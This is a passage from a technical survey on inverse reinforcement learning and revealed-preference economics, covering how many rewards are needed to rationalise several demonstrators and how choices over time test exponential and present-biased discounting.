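An analyst who counts rewards can likewise exclude trivial rewards from the class, but must exclude more than the constant ones. In a single environment, rewards made up only of shaping terms are also trivial. A reward that depends only on the weather is trivial too, because a driver cannot affect it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the state includes a variable the demonstrators cannot affect, no number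 of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant.

### One unused action

Excluding trivial rewards achieves little if the reward can be any function of the state and action. Suppose all the demonstrators act in the same environment and the analyst knows each one's policy in every state that policy reaches. Then a single non-trivial reward makes every demonstrator optimal if and only if some reachable state has an available action that no demonstrator takes there.

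If there is an action that no demonstrator takes in some state, we can give that action a reward of $-1$ in that state and give everything else a reward of 0. Every demonstration is then optimal, because every demonstrator earns 0 and no policy can earn more. The reward is not trivial, because a policy that reaches that state and takes the action earns less.

For the converse, suppose that the demonstrators between them take every available action in every reachable state. The average of their occupancy measures is positive for every reachable state-action pair, so it lies in the interior of the polytope of occupancy measures. Any reward that rationalises all the demonstrations gives each of them the maximum return, so their average has that return too. If some policy earned less, a small step from the average directly away from that policy's occupancy measure would stay inside the polytope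 and, because returns are linear, raise the return above the maximum, which is impossible. So every policy earns the same return, and the reward is trivial.

Suppose three drivers each follow one of the earlier taxi routines. The first never leaves town, the second drives to the airport and waits there, and the third shuttles back and forth. The first two never drive back from the airport, so a reward of $-1$ for that trip rationalises both. It does not rationalise the third driver, who makes the trip. The three drivers' average occupancy measure is about 0.333 for staying in town, 0.209 for driving out, 0.300 for waiting at the airport and 0.158 for driving back. Every entry is positive, so only trivial rewards rationalise all three drivers.

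*Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) gives an example of the same geometry outside reinforcement learning. Decision makers choose points in a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(-0.2,1.2)$ and $(1.2,-0.2)$. They all want both coordinates to be small, but they weigh the coordinates differently, and their choices lie on the two edges that meet at the origin. An analyst who treats these choices as noisy versions of a single decision gets the average, $(0.375,\,0.375)$, which is inside the triangle and is optimal only for the zero linear objective. Forcing the estimate onto the boundary moves it to $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which is optimal for someone who wants both coordinates to be large. Two objectives explain the data exactly, with $6x_1+x_2$ minimised on one edge and $x_1+6x_2$ on the other.

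Two non-trivial rewards are enough for any number of deterministic policies in one environment. In some reachable state with at least two available actions, $a$ and $b$, one reward gives $-1$ for taking $a$ and the other gives $-1$ for taking $b$. Both give 0 otherwise. A deterministic policy takes at most one of these actions in that state, so it earns the maximum of 0 under at least one of the rewards. A thousand drivers with different routines would still have a $K_{\min}$ of at most 2. These rewards don't explain what the drivers did, because they only penalise actions that some of the drivers did not take.

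### One reward for every policy

The count is so low because the definition of rationalising allows ties. Suppose each demonstrated policy must be the only optimal one, treating policies as the same if they behave identically in every state they reach. A reward can then rationalise at most one policy, so $K_{\min}$ is at least the number of distinct policies. For deterministic policies it is exactly that number, because a reward of 0 for a policy's own actions and $-1$ for all others makes that policy the unique optimum. The three taxi drivers then need three rewards. A policy that randomises between actions with different consequences is never the only optimum, so $K_{\min}$ is undefined if the pool contains such a policy.

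For the same behaviour by the three drivers, $K_{\min}$ is therefore 1 if the class includes trivial rewards, 2 if it excludes them and 3 if ties are not allowed.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied a related problem in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A designer has a set of acceptable policies and wants a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. They show that for some sets this is impossible with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state.

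Their examples use two states with two actions each. Write $\pi_{ij}$ for the policy that takes action $i$ in the first state and action $j$ in the second. Suppose the acceptable policies are $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$. If both are optimal and both visit both states, then both actions are optimal in each state, so $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are optimal too. The two acceptable policies together use all four state-action pairs, so this is a small case of the result about unused actions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes another of the examples, in which only $\pi_{21}$ is acceptable. Taking action 2 in the first state means never reaching the second, so $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ always earn the same reward.

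Some of these failures disappear if the acceptable policies need only be near-optimal. If $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ are all exactly optimal, so is $\pi_{22}$. But Abel and colleagues note that if the reward for action 2 is lower than for action 1 in both states, $\pi_{22}$ has a lower return than the other three, although those three no longer have equal returns. Their algorithms find a suitable reward, or determine that none exists, in polynomial time.

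Enlarging the state can also help. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* cites work showing that a simple construction of this kind resolves the example with $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$. For instance, if the state recorded which action the agent took in the other state, a reward could penalise repeating it. But enlarging the state also makes the number of rewards less informative. Each added variable creates new state-action pairs, and the demonstrators are less likely to have used them all, so a single reward of the $-1$ kind is more likely to fit every demonstrator.

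### Payoffs that fit any choice probabilities

Econometricians meet the same problem in their models with a random component of reward, which they call dynamic discrete choice models. Let $\lambda$ be the scale of that component. Rolland and colleagues recall a theorem about any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability. For any discount factor and any function $v$ of the state, the model with reward

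$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)v(s')$$

predicts exactly $\pi$, and $v$ is its value function. The last two terms are the shaping terms from the description of the feasible set. The logarithm, which is never positive, takes the place of the penalties for untaken actions and is more negative the more rarely the demonstrator takes the action.

In the simplest case, $v=0$ and $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. Every state then has a value of zero, so the future does not affect the choice, and the model's probabilities are proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, which equals $\pi$. This reward fits equally well whether the discount factor is 0 or 0.99. Rawat and Rust use it to show that a perfect fit need not reveal the true reward, and they trace the general problem to work including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

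Suppose a taxi driver stays put with probability 0.9 at either rank, and let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. With $v=0$, the reward is $-0.11$ for staying and $-2.30$ for driving, so the driver dislikes driving. If $v$ is instead 10 at the airport and 0 in town, the reward is $-11.30$ for driving out of town and 0.89 for an hour at the airport. Both rewards predict the same behaviour, but under the second the driver prefers the airport and strongly dislikes the drive there.

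The model has $|S||A|$ payoffs but only $|S|(|A|-1)$ free choice probabilities, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. For the taxi, that means four payoffs and two probabilities. Econometricians often remove the extra $|S|$ unknowns by assuming they know the payoff of one action in each state. This makes the reward unique, but every set of choice probabilities still has a reward that fits it, so the assumption doesn't make the model any more testable. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed payoffs are wrong, the model still fits perfectly, but its predictions for a changed environment may be wrong.

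Both extremes of $K_{\min}$ have counterparts here. If the analyst pools everyone's choices into a single set of frequencies, one reward fits those frequencies. If the analyst keeps the demonstrators separate, any two whose choice probabilities differ need different rewards, because a reward predicts only one policy for a given discount factor and $\lambda$.

### Restrictions that let the test fail

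A reward that depends only on the state cannot explain a choice as a like or dislike of the action itself. Such a reward rationalises the driver who never leaves town only if $R_T\ge R_A$, and the one who waits at the airport only if $R_A\ge R_T$. A free state-action reward could rationalise both, but a state-only reward can do so only if it is constant, so without trivial rewards $K_{\min}$ rises from 1 to 2. No non-trivial state-only reward rationalises the driver who shuttles, because waiting at the better rank would always earn more reward.

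The restriction also limits choice probabilities. Under a state-only reward, the odds of heading for the airport rather than town depend only on the difference between the values of the two places, so they are the same from either rank. The driver who stays put with probability 0.9 everywhere has odds of 1 to 9 from town and 9 to 1 from the airport, which no state-only reward can produce. The driver probably stays put because driving takes fuel or effort, which a state-only reward cannot include. Rawat and Rust note that state-only rewards rarely suit economic applications, where utility usually depends on the action taken.

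Restricting the reward to a few features prevents the analyst from penalising a single state-action pair. With two features, the feature expectations of all policies usually fill a polygon. Any non-zero pair of weights picks out either one corner or one whole edge, so one reward can rationalise the policies at no more than two corners. If the demonstrations occupy $m$ different corners, they need at least $m/2$ rewards. With unrestricted rewards, two would be enough however large $m$ was. Rolland and colleagues note that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. But a set that leaves out something the demonstrators cared about can make one reward look like several. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues argued in 2010 that features inevitably leave out some such factors.

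Requiring the demonstrated route to beat the alternatives by a minimum margin rules out ties and near-ties. This is a stricter version of a preference in the original form of inverse reinforcement learning, where Ng and Russell favoured the feasible rewards that made the observed actions better than the alternatives by as much as possible. The courier's bridge and park routes tie at $w\approx0.56$, so a single reward rationalises both. If each route must beat the other by at least 0.1, a bridge trajectory requires $w$ to be at most about 0.47 and a park trajectory requires it to be at least about 0.65. $K_{\min}$ is then 2, and values in between rationalise neither route. A margin is meaningful only if the reward's scale is fixed, here by a penalty of 1 per step, because multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies every margin by ten.

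The effect of a margin also depends on which alternatives it applies to. If the observed policy must beat all other policies by any positive margin, each policy again needs its own reward. If the margin applies only to actions that nobody in the pool takes, an unrestricted state-action reward can easily satisfy it by assigning $-1$ to each of those actions and 0 to the rest. The criticism from Ziebart and colleagues also applies to margins. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, so requiring the observed behaviour to beat the alternatives by a margin may rule out the true reward.

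Observing the same demonstrators in several environments narrows down the reward more than any restriction within one environment, provided that the reward stays the same. Amin and Singh assume a state-only reward and let the experimenter choose the transitions. A reward must then satisfy the optimality inequalities from every experiment. Some of the environments offer a choice between two states, where one action stays in the current state and the other switches. A single experiment can include many such pairs and so eliminate half the candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. The experimenter then has the demonstrator choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. With $d$ states, the number of experiments needed to find every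 state's reward to within $\epsilon$, up to scale and an added constant, grows as $\log(d/\epsilon)$.

The same design can expose inconsistency. Suppose the only states are a harbour, a station and a stadium. In three separate experiments, a driver chooses the harbour over the station, the station over the stadium, and the stadium over the harbour. Only a constant reward fits these choices, because $R$ must be equal in all three places. The choices form a cycle, as in a violation of GARP, but a constant reward can still rationalise them because no step in the cycle is strict.

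Amin and Singh also tested a more limited experimenter, who could only add walls to a $10\times10$ grid. For comparison, they applied a standard method to 100 randomly generated single environments with ten settings each. Even the best result misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5, when the highest reward was 10.

Changing the environment is not enough by itself if the reward may depend on the action. If there is an action in some state that nobody takes in any of the environments, a reward of $-1$ for it and 0 for everything else still rationalises every demonstration, whatever the transition probabilities are. Changing the environment has more effect in models with choice probabilities. Each new environment adds $|S||A|$ equations but only $|S|$ unknown values, so the equations for a common reward soon outnumber the unknowns.

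Demonstrators may have a single aim even when no single reward explains their behavior across environments. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers aims about what is possible, such as always being able to return to the starting point. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as such an aim. But if the aim really depends on the transitions, no single reward does so in every environment. A courier who always keeps a way back to the depot could therefore seem to need a new reward each time a road closes.

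### Different patience instead of different rewards

So far, all demonstrators have had the same discount factor. If it may differ between them, a difference in patience can sometimes replace a second reward. For a general $\gamma$, the courier's two routes tie at

$$w=0.8\gamma-0.2\gamma^2,$$

which is 0.56 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.35 for $\gamma=0.5$. A courier with $w=0.45$ crosses the bridge if patient ($\gamma=0.9$) and drives through the park if impatient ($\gamma=0.5$). The traffic comes on the second step and the park's extra step comes third, so the impatient courier gives the extra step less weight. Each route is strictly better for the courier who takes it. With a common discount factor, that would require two rewards.

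This freedom can also explain behaviour that looked inconsistent. During the roadworks, the routes tie at $w=0.5\gamma-0.5\gamma^2$, which is below the earlier boundary for every positive $\gamma$. So one $w$ and one positive discount factor cannot explain why a courier drove through the park before the roadworks and took the bridge during them. But if the courier's discount factor could change from 0.1 to 0.5, $w=0.1$ would explain both choices. Requiring each person to keep the same discount factor rules out this explanation while still allowing patience to differ between people.

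In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share one reward but have different, unknown discount factors. Their example is doctors who take patients off ventilators at different speeds, and they interpret a more aggressive approach as a smaller discount factor. In their simplest test problem, an agent chooses among three actions and tries again if the move fails. From either intermediate state, the agent continues to the final state and collects that state's reward as well.

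| Action leads to | Chance of success | Reward on arrival | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 0.95 | 10 | $\gamma<0.432$ |
| First intermediate state | 0.90 | 6 | $0.432<\gamma<0.876$ |
| Second intermediate state | 0.60 | 7 | $\gamma>0.876$ |

One reward therefore produces three policies, each strictly best for its own range of discount factors. If the three policies shared a discount factor, only a trivial reward could make them all optimal, because together they use every action at the start and nothing that happens later depends on the agent's choices.

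Yao and colleagues also tested how far the data limit the choice of discount factors, using a model with choice probabilities and a state-only reward. They tried every combination of discount factors on a grid with steps of 0.01. With two experts in this problem, every combination had a reward that reproduced both policies. With three experts, in this problem and in two others, only the true discount factors had a reward that reproduced all the policies. Each extra expert, like an extra environment, adds more equations than unknowns, so the freedom to choose discount factors helps less as the number of experts grows.

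A reward fitted with the wrong discount factors may also perform poorly on new tasks, as about 40% of the rewards that fitted the two experts did. A simple extension of Ng and Russell's method can assign several experts the same discount factor and leave their policies tied. Yao and colleagues therefore require each expert's policy to be strictly better than each of the others in at least one state. In the three-action problem, their linear-programming method estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but were not the true values.

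An analyst who reports $K_{\min}$ should therefore say whether it counts rewards or pairs of a reward and a discount factor. The two couriers with $w=0.45$ count as two pairs because they share one reward but have different discount factors. Choices between earlier and later payments can help separate impatience from taste, and economists have developed tests that use such choices to estimate or bound the discount factor.

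## Revealed-preference tests of choices over time

GARP puts almost no limit on how a shopper divides money between months. If a household spends 40 in March and 400 in April, one utility function can rationalise both baskets as long as they form no cycle. The standard economic theory of choice over time, exponential discounting, is stricter. It assumes that the consumer has the same utility function in every period and a single discount factor $\gamma$, and it weights utility $t$ periods ahead by $\gamma^t$, as the return does in a Markov decision process. Testing this theory is close to testing whether one reward explains a whole stream of behaviour.

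### The value of a unit of money

Consider a consumer who knows all future prices and income and can borrow or lend freely at a known interest rate. Let $c_t$ be the bundle the consumer buys in period $t$, and let $\rho_t$ be that period's prices, discounted back to period 0 at the market interest rate. With lifetime wealth $W$, the consumer's problem is

$$\max\ \sum_t\gamma^t u(c_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t\rho_t\cdot c_t\le W.$$

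The prices $\rho_t$ already include interest, so $\gamma$ measures only the consumer's own impatience.

Under the best plan, an extra unit of discounted money adds the same amount to lifetime utility whichever period the consumer spends it in. If it added more in June than in March, the consumer would gain by moving money from March to June. Browning (1989), in *A Nonparametric Test of the Life-Cycle Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, built a test on this fact. Call the common value $\lambda$. For every good the consumer buys in period $t$, $\gamma^t$ times its marginal utility must equal $\lambda$ times its discounted price. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so for any two periods $s$ and $t$,

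$$u(c_s)\le u(c_t)+\lambda\gamma^{-t}\rho_t\cdot(c_s-c_t).$$

Rescaling utility sets $\lambda$ to 1. Gauthier (2025) proves the converse in *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency*. If some numbers $u_t$ and some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 satisfy all these inequalities, then a concave, increasing utility function with discount factor $\gamma$ rationalises the data.

These are Afriat's inequalities with one change. Afriat's theorem allows a separate positive multiplier for each purchase, whereas here the multiplier in period $t$ must be $\gamma^{-t}$, so a single unknown replaces all of them. Data that pass this test therefore pass GARP, but data that pass GARP may fail it. Adding the inequalities around a cycle of periods $t_1,t_2,\dots,t_M$ and back to $t_1$ shows where the two tests differ. The utilities cancel, leaving

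$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\gamma^{-t_i}\rho_{t_i}\cdot(c_{t_{i+1}}-c_{t_i})\ge0.$$

GARP forbids a cycle only if no term is positive and at least one is negative. Browning's condition, which mathematicians call cyclical monotonicity, forbids every cycle whose terms have a negative sum, even if some are positive.

The sum is meaningful because money has a fixed value across periods. Gauthier shows that such a consumer acts in each period as if maximising $u(c)-\gamma^{-t}\rho_t\cdot c$ with no budget constraint. Dziewulski and colleagues note that, by a related result of Brown and Calsamiglia (2007), Browning's condition also characterises quasilinear utility, the utility of goods plus the money left over. The same logic applies to consumers who care about the characteristics of goods, much as a reward may depend on features. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) shows that the lifetime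 condition implies the condition for sensible choices within each period and also restricts how the consumer spreads spending over time.

The difference is clearest with one good, where GARP can never fail because any increasing function rationalises the purchases. Suppose a household buys 10 kilos of coffee in period 0 at a discounted price of 1.0, and 12 kilos in period 1 at a discounted price of 1.2. The two inequalities are

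$$u_1\le u_0+1.0\times(12-10),\qquad u_0\le u_1+\frac{1.2}{\gamma}\times(10-12).$$

Adding them gives $0\le2-2.4/\gamma$, so $\gamma\ge1.2$. The theory allows no discount factor above 1, so none that it allows fits these choices. A rising discounted price means that the price of coffee rose faster than savings earned interest, so a household that did not value later coffee more than earlier coffee should have bought more of it in period 0.

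If the discounted price had instead fallen from 1.0 to 0.95, the same rise in consumption would have required only $\gamma\ge0.95$. In general, when consumption of a single good rises from one period to the next, $\gamma$ must be at least the ratio of the new discounted price to the old one, and when consumption falls, $\gamma$ must be at most that ratio. A series of purchases can therefore give both lower and upper bounds on the discount factor, and the purchases fail the test if a lower bound exceeds an upper bound.

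### Nations and households

Browning applied his condition to postwar aggregate data for the UK, the US and Canada. The data for all three countries violate it, although long sub-periods are consistent with it. He found that the UK results suggested particular modifications of the theory and that several alternative hypotheses fitted the data exactly. He concluded that such time series are poorly suited to parametric tests of the competing theories.

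Deaton (1986), in *Life-Cycle Models of Consumption*, used a simpler check on American data for 1954 to 1984. Without discounting, and if the utility of consumption does not depend on hours worked, consumption should rise when the real after-tax interest rate is positive and fall when it is negative. Consumption rose in every year except 1974, but the real rate was negative in 17 of the 31 years, so the condition held in only 15. Allowing for impatience hardly improves the fit. Deaton remarks that a negative rate of time preference would fit much better, but like the coffee buyer's $\gamma$ of 1.2, it has the awkward implication that people value later consumption more than present consumption.

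He also tried letting the utility of consumption depend on hours worked. Under that assumption, hours must rise in any year when discounted wages rise, consumption rises and the real interest rate is negative. Hours fell in 5 of the 16 such years.

Deaton blamed the aggregation more than the theory. If everyone's consumption rises steadily with age in a stable population, total consumption stays constant, because young people with low consumption replace old people with high consumption who die. If incomes grow from one generation to the next, the total can rise even while every individual is cutting back. A test that treats the nation as one consumer can therefore fail even when every person passes.

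Household data avoid this problem, but most households fail too. Gauthier studied purchases of 375 grocery goods by 494 American households between June 1991 and June 1993, grouped into four-week periods. He used an efficiency index to measure how far each household was from passing. The index equals 1 for an exact pass and falls the more the test has to inflate the cost of alternative bundles to make the choices look optimal. The highest score was 0.956, so no household passed exactly.

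The index is the product of a GARP component, which averaged 0.955, and a component for consistency over time, which averaged 0.837, so timing was the larger source of failure. The best-fitting discount factors averaged 0.877 per four-week period. At that rate, utility a year ahead gets less than a fifth of the weight of present utility, which seems too steep to be impatience alone. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, found that 84.3% of single-person households failed the exact test, but they could not reject exponential discounting once they allowed for measurement error.

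The test also depends on assumptions about foresight and credit. Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that if consumers face uncertainty, unobserved shocks to income or wealth can account for any path of the multipliers. An unobserved interest rate can do the same, which covers the case of a household that cannot borrow. Allowing for either leaves the test with no content beyond GARP, but if the test rules out both, a household that lost a job or reached its credit limit can fail even though its tastes never changed.

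### Many budgets and one good

Household surveys record purchases of many goods, but only one stream of purchases per household. In laboratory experiments, researchers can instead use a single good, money, and have the same person divide it between dates many times at different prices. *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2020) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such data to be consistent with exponential discounting and concave utility.

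Let $x^k_t$ be the money a person takes at date $t$ from budget $k$, and $p^k_t$ its price. When the person takes a positive amount at each date and utility is smooth, the best choice satisfies

$$\gamma^t u'(x^k_t)=\lambda^k p^k_t,$$

where $\lambda^k$ is the value of extra money in budget $k$. The analyst sees the amounts and prices but not $u'$, $\lambda^k$ or $\gamma$. Echenique and colleagues look for comparisons in which these unknowns cancel or have an effect of known sign.

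Concavity means that marginal utility is no higher where the amount is larger. With one budget and no discounting, a person who takes more money at one date than at another must therefore face a price at the first date that is no higher than at the second. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) explains that the same argument works when equally likely states of the world replace dates. The consumer who bought only the more expensive of two equally likely claims violated the same rule.

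With several budgets, the values $\lambda^k$ may differ. To cancel them, the analyst lists pairs of a larger and a smaller amount so that every budget supplies as many larger amounts as smaller ones. Echenique and colleagues call such a list balanced. A person who discounts may also take more money at an expensive date simply because it comes sooner. Discounting can't explain the choices in this way if the dates of the larger amounts add up to at least as much as those of the smaller ones.

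The axiom combines these steps. Take any balanced list of $n$ pairs with $x^{k_i}_{t_i}>x^{l_i}_{s_i}$ in each pair. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n t_i\ge\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\quad\text{implies}\quad\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p^{k_i}_{t_i}}{p^{l_i}_{s_i}}\le1.$$

Echenique and colleagues prove that this holds if and only if exponential discounting with a concave utility function and $\gamma \le 1$ can explain the data. In practice, they take logarithms of the first-order conditions, which makes the conditions linear in the logarithms of the unknowns, and use a linear programme to check whether they have a solution.

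A single budget can fail this test. *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2025) gives an example in which a consumer takes the amounts $(3,2,4)$ at dates 0, 1 and 2, with prices $(8,2,1)$. Taking more at date 0 than at date 1, at four times the price, requires $\gamma\le0.25$. Taking more at date 2 than at date 0, at an eighth of the price, requires $\gamma^2\ge0.125$, or $\gamma\ge0.354$, so no discount factor satisfies both conditions. Using the first pair of dates twice and the second pair once shows the same failure in the axiom. The dates then sum to 2 on each side, but the product of the price ratios is $4\times4\times\tfrac18=2$.

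Weaker theories require the price condition to hold for fewer lists. Echenique and colleagues worked out the restriction for each theory and applied the tests to two earlier experiments. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) asked 97 people to make 45 choices each, dividing 100 tokens between a sooner and a later payment every time. The sooner payment came after 0, 7 or 35 days, and the later one came 35, 70 or 98 days after that. Each combination of dates was offered with five pairs of rates for converting tokens to money. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) asked 1,060 members of an American internet panel to divide \$500 between two payments in 12 choices. The first payment came immediately or after four weeks, the second came four or eight weeks later, and the interest rate was 0%, 0.5%, 1% or 3%.

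| Theory | Lists of pairs that must satisfy the price condition | Pass, Andreoni and Sprenger | Pass, Carvalho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting | Dates of larger amounts sum to at least those of smaller amounts | 29.9% | 21.0% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, present-biased | As above, with at least as many larger as smaller amounts after date 0 | 29.9% | 21.6% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, any bias | As for exponential, with equally many larger and smaller amounts after date 0 | 29.9% | 22.2% |
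| Any decreasing weights on dates | Dates can be matched so that no larger amount comes before its partner | 39.2% | 27.8% |
| Any weights on dates | Each date appears equally often on both sides | 42.3% | 29.9% |
| A separate utility function for each date | Each pair compares amounts at the same date | 51.6% | 43.3% |

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which applies the same extra weight to all future dates, explains the choices of almost nobody whose choices exponential discounting doesn't already explain. In the first experiment, this may be partly because more than 80% of those who passed the exponential test never took money at the earliest date, and the exponential and present-biased theories make the same predictions for such people. But participants in the second experiment chose extreme allocations much less often, and quasi-hyperbolic discounting still explained the choices of only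 12 more people out of 1,060.

The last row matters most for reward inference. A separate utility function for each date corresponds to a reward that can change freely with the date but is still summed over time. About half the participants in each experiment failed even this test. In the second experiment, all 601 people who failed did so in a simple way. Between two budgets, each took more money at one date and less at another, although the first date had become relatively more expensive.

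Most people who failed the exponential test made two kinds of choice that are each compatible with exponential discounting, but not together. They sometimes delayed money without any price advantage, which the theory allows only if $\gamma=1$, and sometimes took more money at a more expensive date, which it forbids when $\gamma=1$. Among those who also failed the test with a separate utility function for each date, 45 of 47 people in the first experiment and 570 of 601 in the second made both kinds of choice.

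### People who change their plans

Someone may prefer 110 euros in eleven weeks to 100 in ten, but take 100 euros today over 110 next week. Economists call this a preference reversal, and quasi-hyperbolic discounting is the usual model of it. At date $t$, the person maximises

$$u(c_t)+\beta\sum_{i\ge1}\gamma^i u(c_{t+i}),$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\beta=0.8$, $\gamma=1$ and utility equals money, next week's 110 is worth only 88 today. When both payments are in the future, $\beta$ reduces them equally and the person prefers to wait.

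The person therefore makes plans that they later want to change. Blow and colleagues treat each date's decision as the move of a separate "self" in a game. A sophisticated person knows that later selves will overspend and takes this into account. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of an extra unit of wealth that the self at date $i$ would spend immediately. For a sophisticated person, the multiplier on discounted prices is no longer $\gamma^{-t}$ but

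$$\psi_t=\gamma^{-t}\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{1-(1-\beta)\mu_i}.$$

Every factor in the product is greater than 1, so the multipliers rise over time. Blow and colleagues' test looks for any rising sequence $\psi_t$ and any utilities $u_t$ that satisfy

$$u_s\le u_t+\psi_t\rho_t\cdot(c_s-c_t)\quad\text{for all }s,t.$$

This is a linear programme. It is stricter than GARP, which allows any positive multipliers, but looser than exponential discounting with $\gamma<1$, which requires them to grow at a constant rate. The coffee buyer still fails, because rising multipliers make the later coffee even more expensive. But the consumer who took $(3,2,4)$ passes. With multipliers of 1, 5 and 7, marginal utility is 10 at an amount of 2, 8 at 3 and 7 at 4, so it falls as the amount rises, as concavity requires.

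A naive person, who wrongly expects later selves to follow the plan, satisfies the same inequalities. Purchases therefore cannot distinguish naive from sophisticated people without further assumptions about utility. The limit $\gamma\le1$ is also necessary. If people could value the future more than the present, the multipliers would not have to rise and the test would reduce to GARP.

Blow and colleagues applied the test to a Spanish spending survey for 1985 to 1997, with 21,866 observations on 3,134 households that the survey followed for up to eight quarters. To make perfect foresight more plausible, they kept only couples in which the husband worked full time and the wife was outside the labour force throughout. They report that quasi-hyperbolic discounting described spending significantly better than exponential discounting, even after allowing for its greater flexibility. The average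 estimates were about 0.96 for the ordinary discount factor and 0.84 for $\beta$. The share of households whose behaviour fitted the model fell as total spending rose.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid, in a manuscript that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted in 2025, argue that the test is too lax because it lets the analyst choose $\mu_i$ freely, even though the utility function and prices determine how much of an extra unit of wealth a self would spend. For example, suppose someone with smooth, strictly concave utility consumes $(10,12,12)$ over the last three periods of life, at discounted prices of $(2.5,2,1)$.

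In the second period, the person's choice satisfies $u'(c_2)=\beta\gamma(\rho_2/\rho_3)u'(c_3)$. Consumption is the same in the last two periods, so $\beta\gamma=1/2$. The condition for the first period is

$$\frac{u'(c_1)}{u'(c_2)}=\gamma\,\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2}\big(1-(1-\beta)\mu_2\big).$$

Since $c_1$ is smaller than $c_2$, the left side must exceed 1. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=1/2$, the right side also exceeds 1 if $\mu_2$ is below 0.4, so the data pass the test with $\mu_2=0.2$. But when $\beta\gamma=1/2$, the second self always makes consumption equal in the last two periods. That self spends 2 of every 3 extra units of money immediately and saves 1, so $\mu_2$ is $2/3$. The right side is then $1.25(1+\gamma)/3$, which is at most about 0.83, so no one with these preferences would have made the choices that pass the test.

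Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that, for standard kinds of utility function, the problem occurs throughout whole regions of possible data, not only when consumption is equal in two periods. Requiring $\mu_i$ to match the utility function makes the test stricter, but the test still accepts some explanations in which the observed consumption does not result from optimal choices. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also show that the data can determine $\beta$ and $\gamma$ exactly, with $\gamma$ below 1, in cases where Blow and colleagues' method also accepts $\gamma=1$. This casts doubt on both the Spanish estimates and the number of households the model explains. Browning's test for exponential discounting does not have this flaw, because its first-order conditions are sufficient as well as necessary.

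The evidence for present bias is mixed. The Spanish study supports it, but with a test that is too permissive. The experiments find little need for present bias to explain choices, but they involve payments of money, and Blow and colleagues cite Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), who found present bias in decisions about effort but not about small sums of money.

### Deciding when to stop looking

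So far, the analyst has known everything that affected the choice except the chooser's tastes. Suppose instead that a factory inspector takes as many noisy measurements of each part as seem worthwhile, then declares it faulty or sound. The inspector will sometimes pass one faulty part and reject another. If the record shows only each part's true condition and the verdict, the inspector can seem to be following two different rewards, even though the aim may have been the same throughout and only the measurements differed.

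In a Bayesian stopping problem, the decision maker chooses at each step either to make another observation, at a cost, or to stop and incur a cost that depends on the true state and the final action. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020) ask when an analyst who sees only the true states and final actions can call the behaviour optimal. The problem has infinitely many possible strategies, unlike a finite Markov decision process, so the analyst cannot check the observed strategy against all the others.

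They therefore observe the same decision maker in several environments. The accuracy and cost of each observation stay the same, but the stopping costs differ. Let $\sigma_m$ stand for the decision maker's strategy in environment $m$ and $q_m$ for the stopping costs there. In informal terms, the analyst looks for stopping costs in each environment such that, for any two environments $m$ and $n$,

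$$J(\sigma_m,q_m)\le J(\sigma_n,q_m),$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. In each environment, the decision maker must do at least as well with the strategy they used there as they would have done with any strategy they used elsewhere. The final action must also be the best one given what the decision maker believed on stopping. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy express these requirements as convex inequalities that are necessary and sufficient given what the analyst can observe. If the inequalities have a solution, the solutions form a set of possible costs.

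Suppose half of all parts are faulty, and the inspector is right 90% of the time at station 1 and 70% of the time at station 2, whatever the part's condition. Let a mistake cost $L_1$ at the first station and $L_2$ at the second, and let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the expected costs of taking measurements. The two comparisons are

$$0.1L_1+C_1\le0.3L_1+C_2,\qquad 0.3L_2+C_2\le0.1L_2+C_1.$$

Together, these conditions require $0.2L_2\le C_1-C_2\le0.2L_1$, so $L_1\ge L_2$. The inspector's behaviour is consistent with optimal stopping if mistakes matter at least as much at station 1, where the inspector took more care, as at station 2. If the analyst knows that mistakes matter more at station 2, the same record refutes optimal stopping.

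With only one station, the analyst has no second strategy to compare. An accuracy of 70% could result from high measurement costs, low costs for mistakes or an inspector who stops too soon. Each added environment adds inequalities and shrinks the set of possible costs. As in Browning's test, summing the comparisons around a cycle cancels an unknown that the environments share, here the measurement costs $C_m$.

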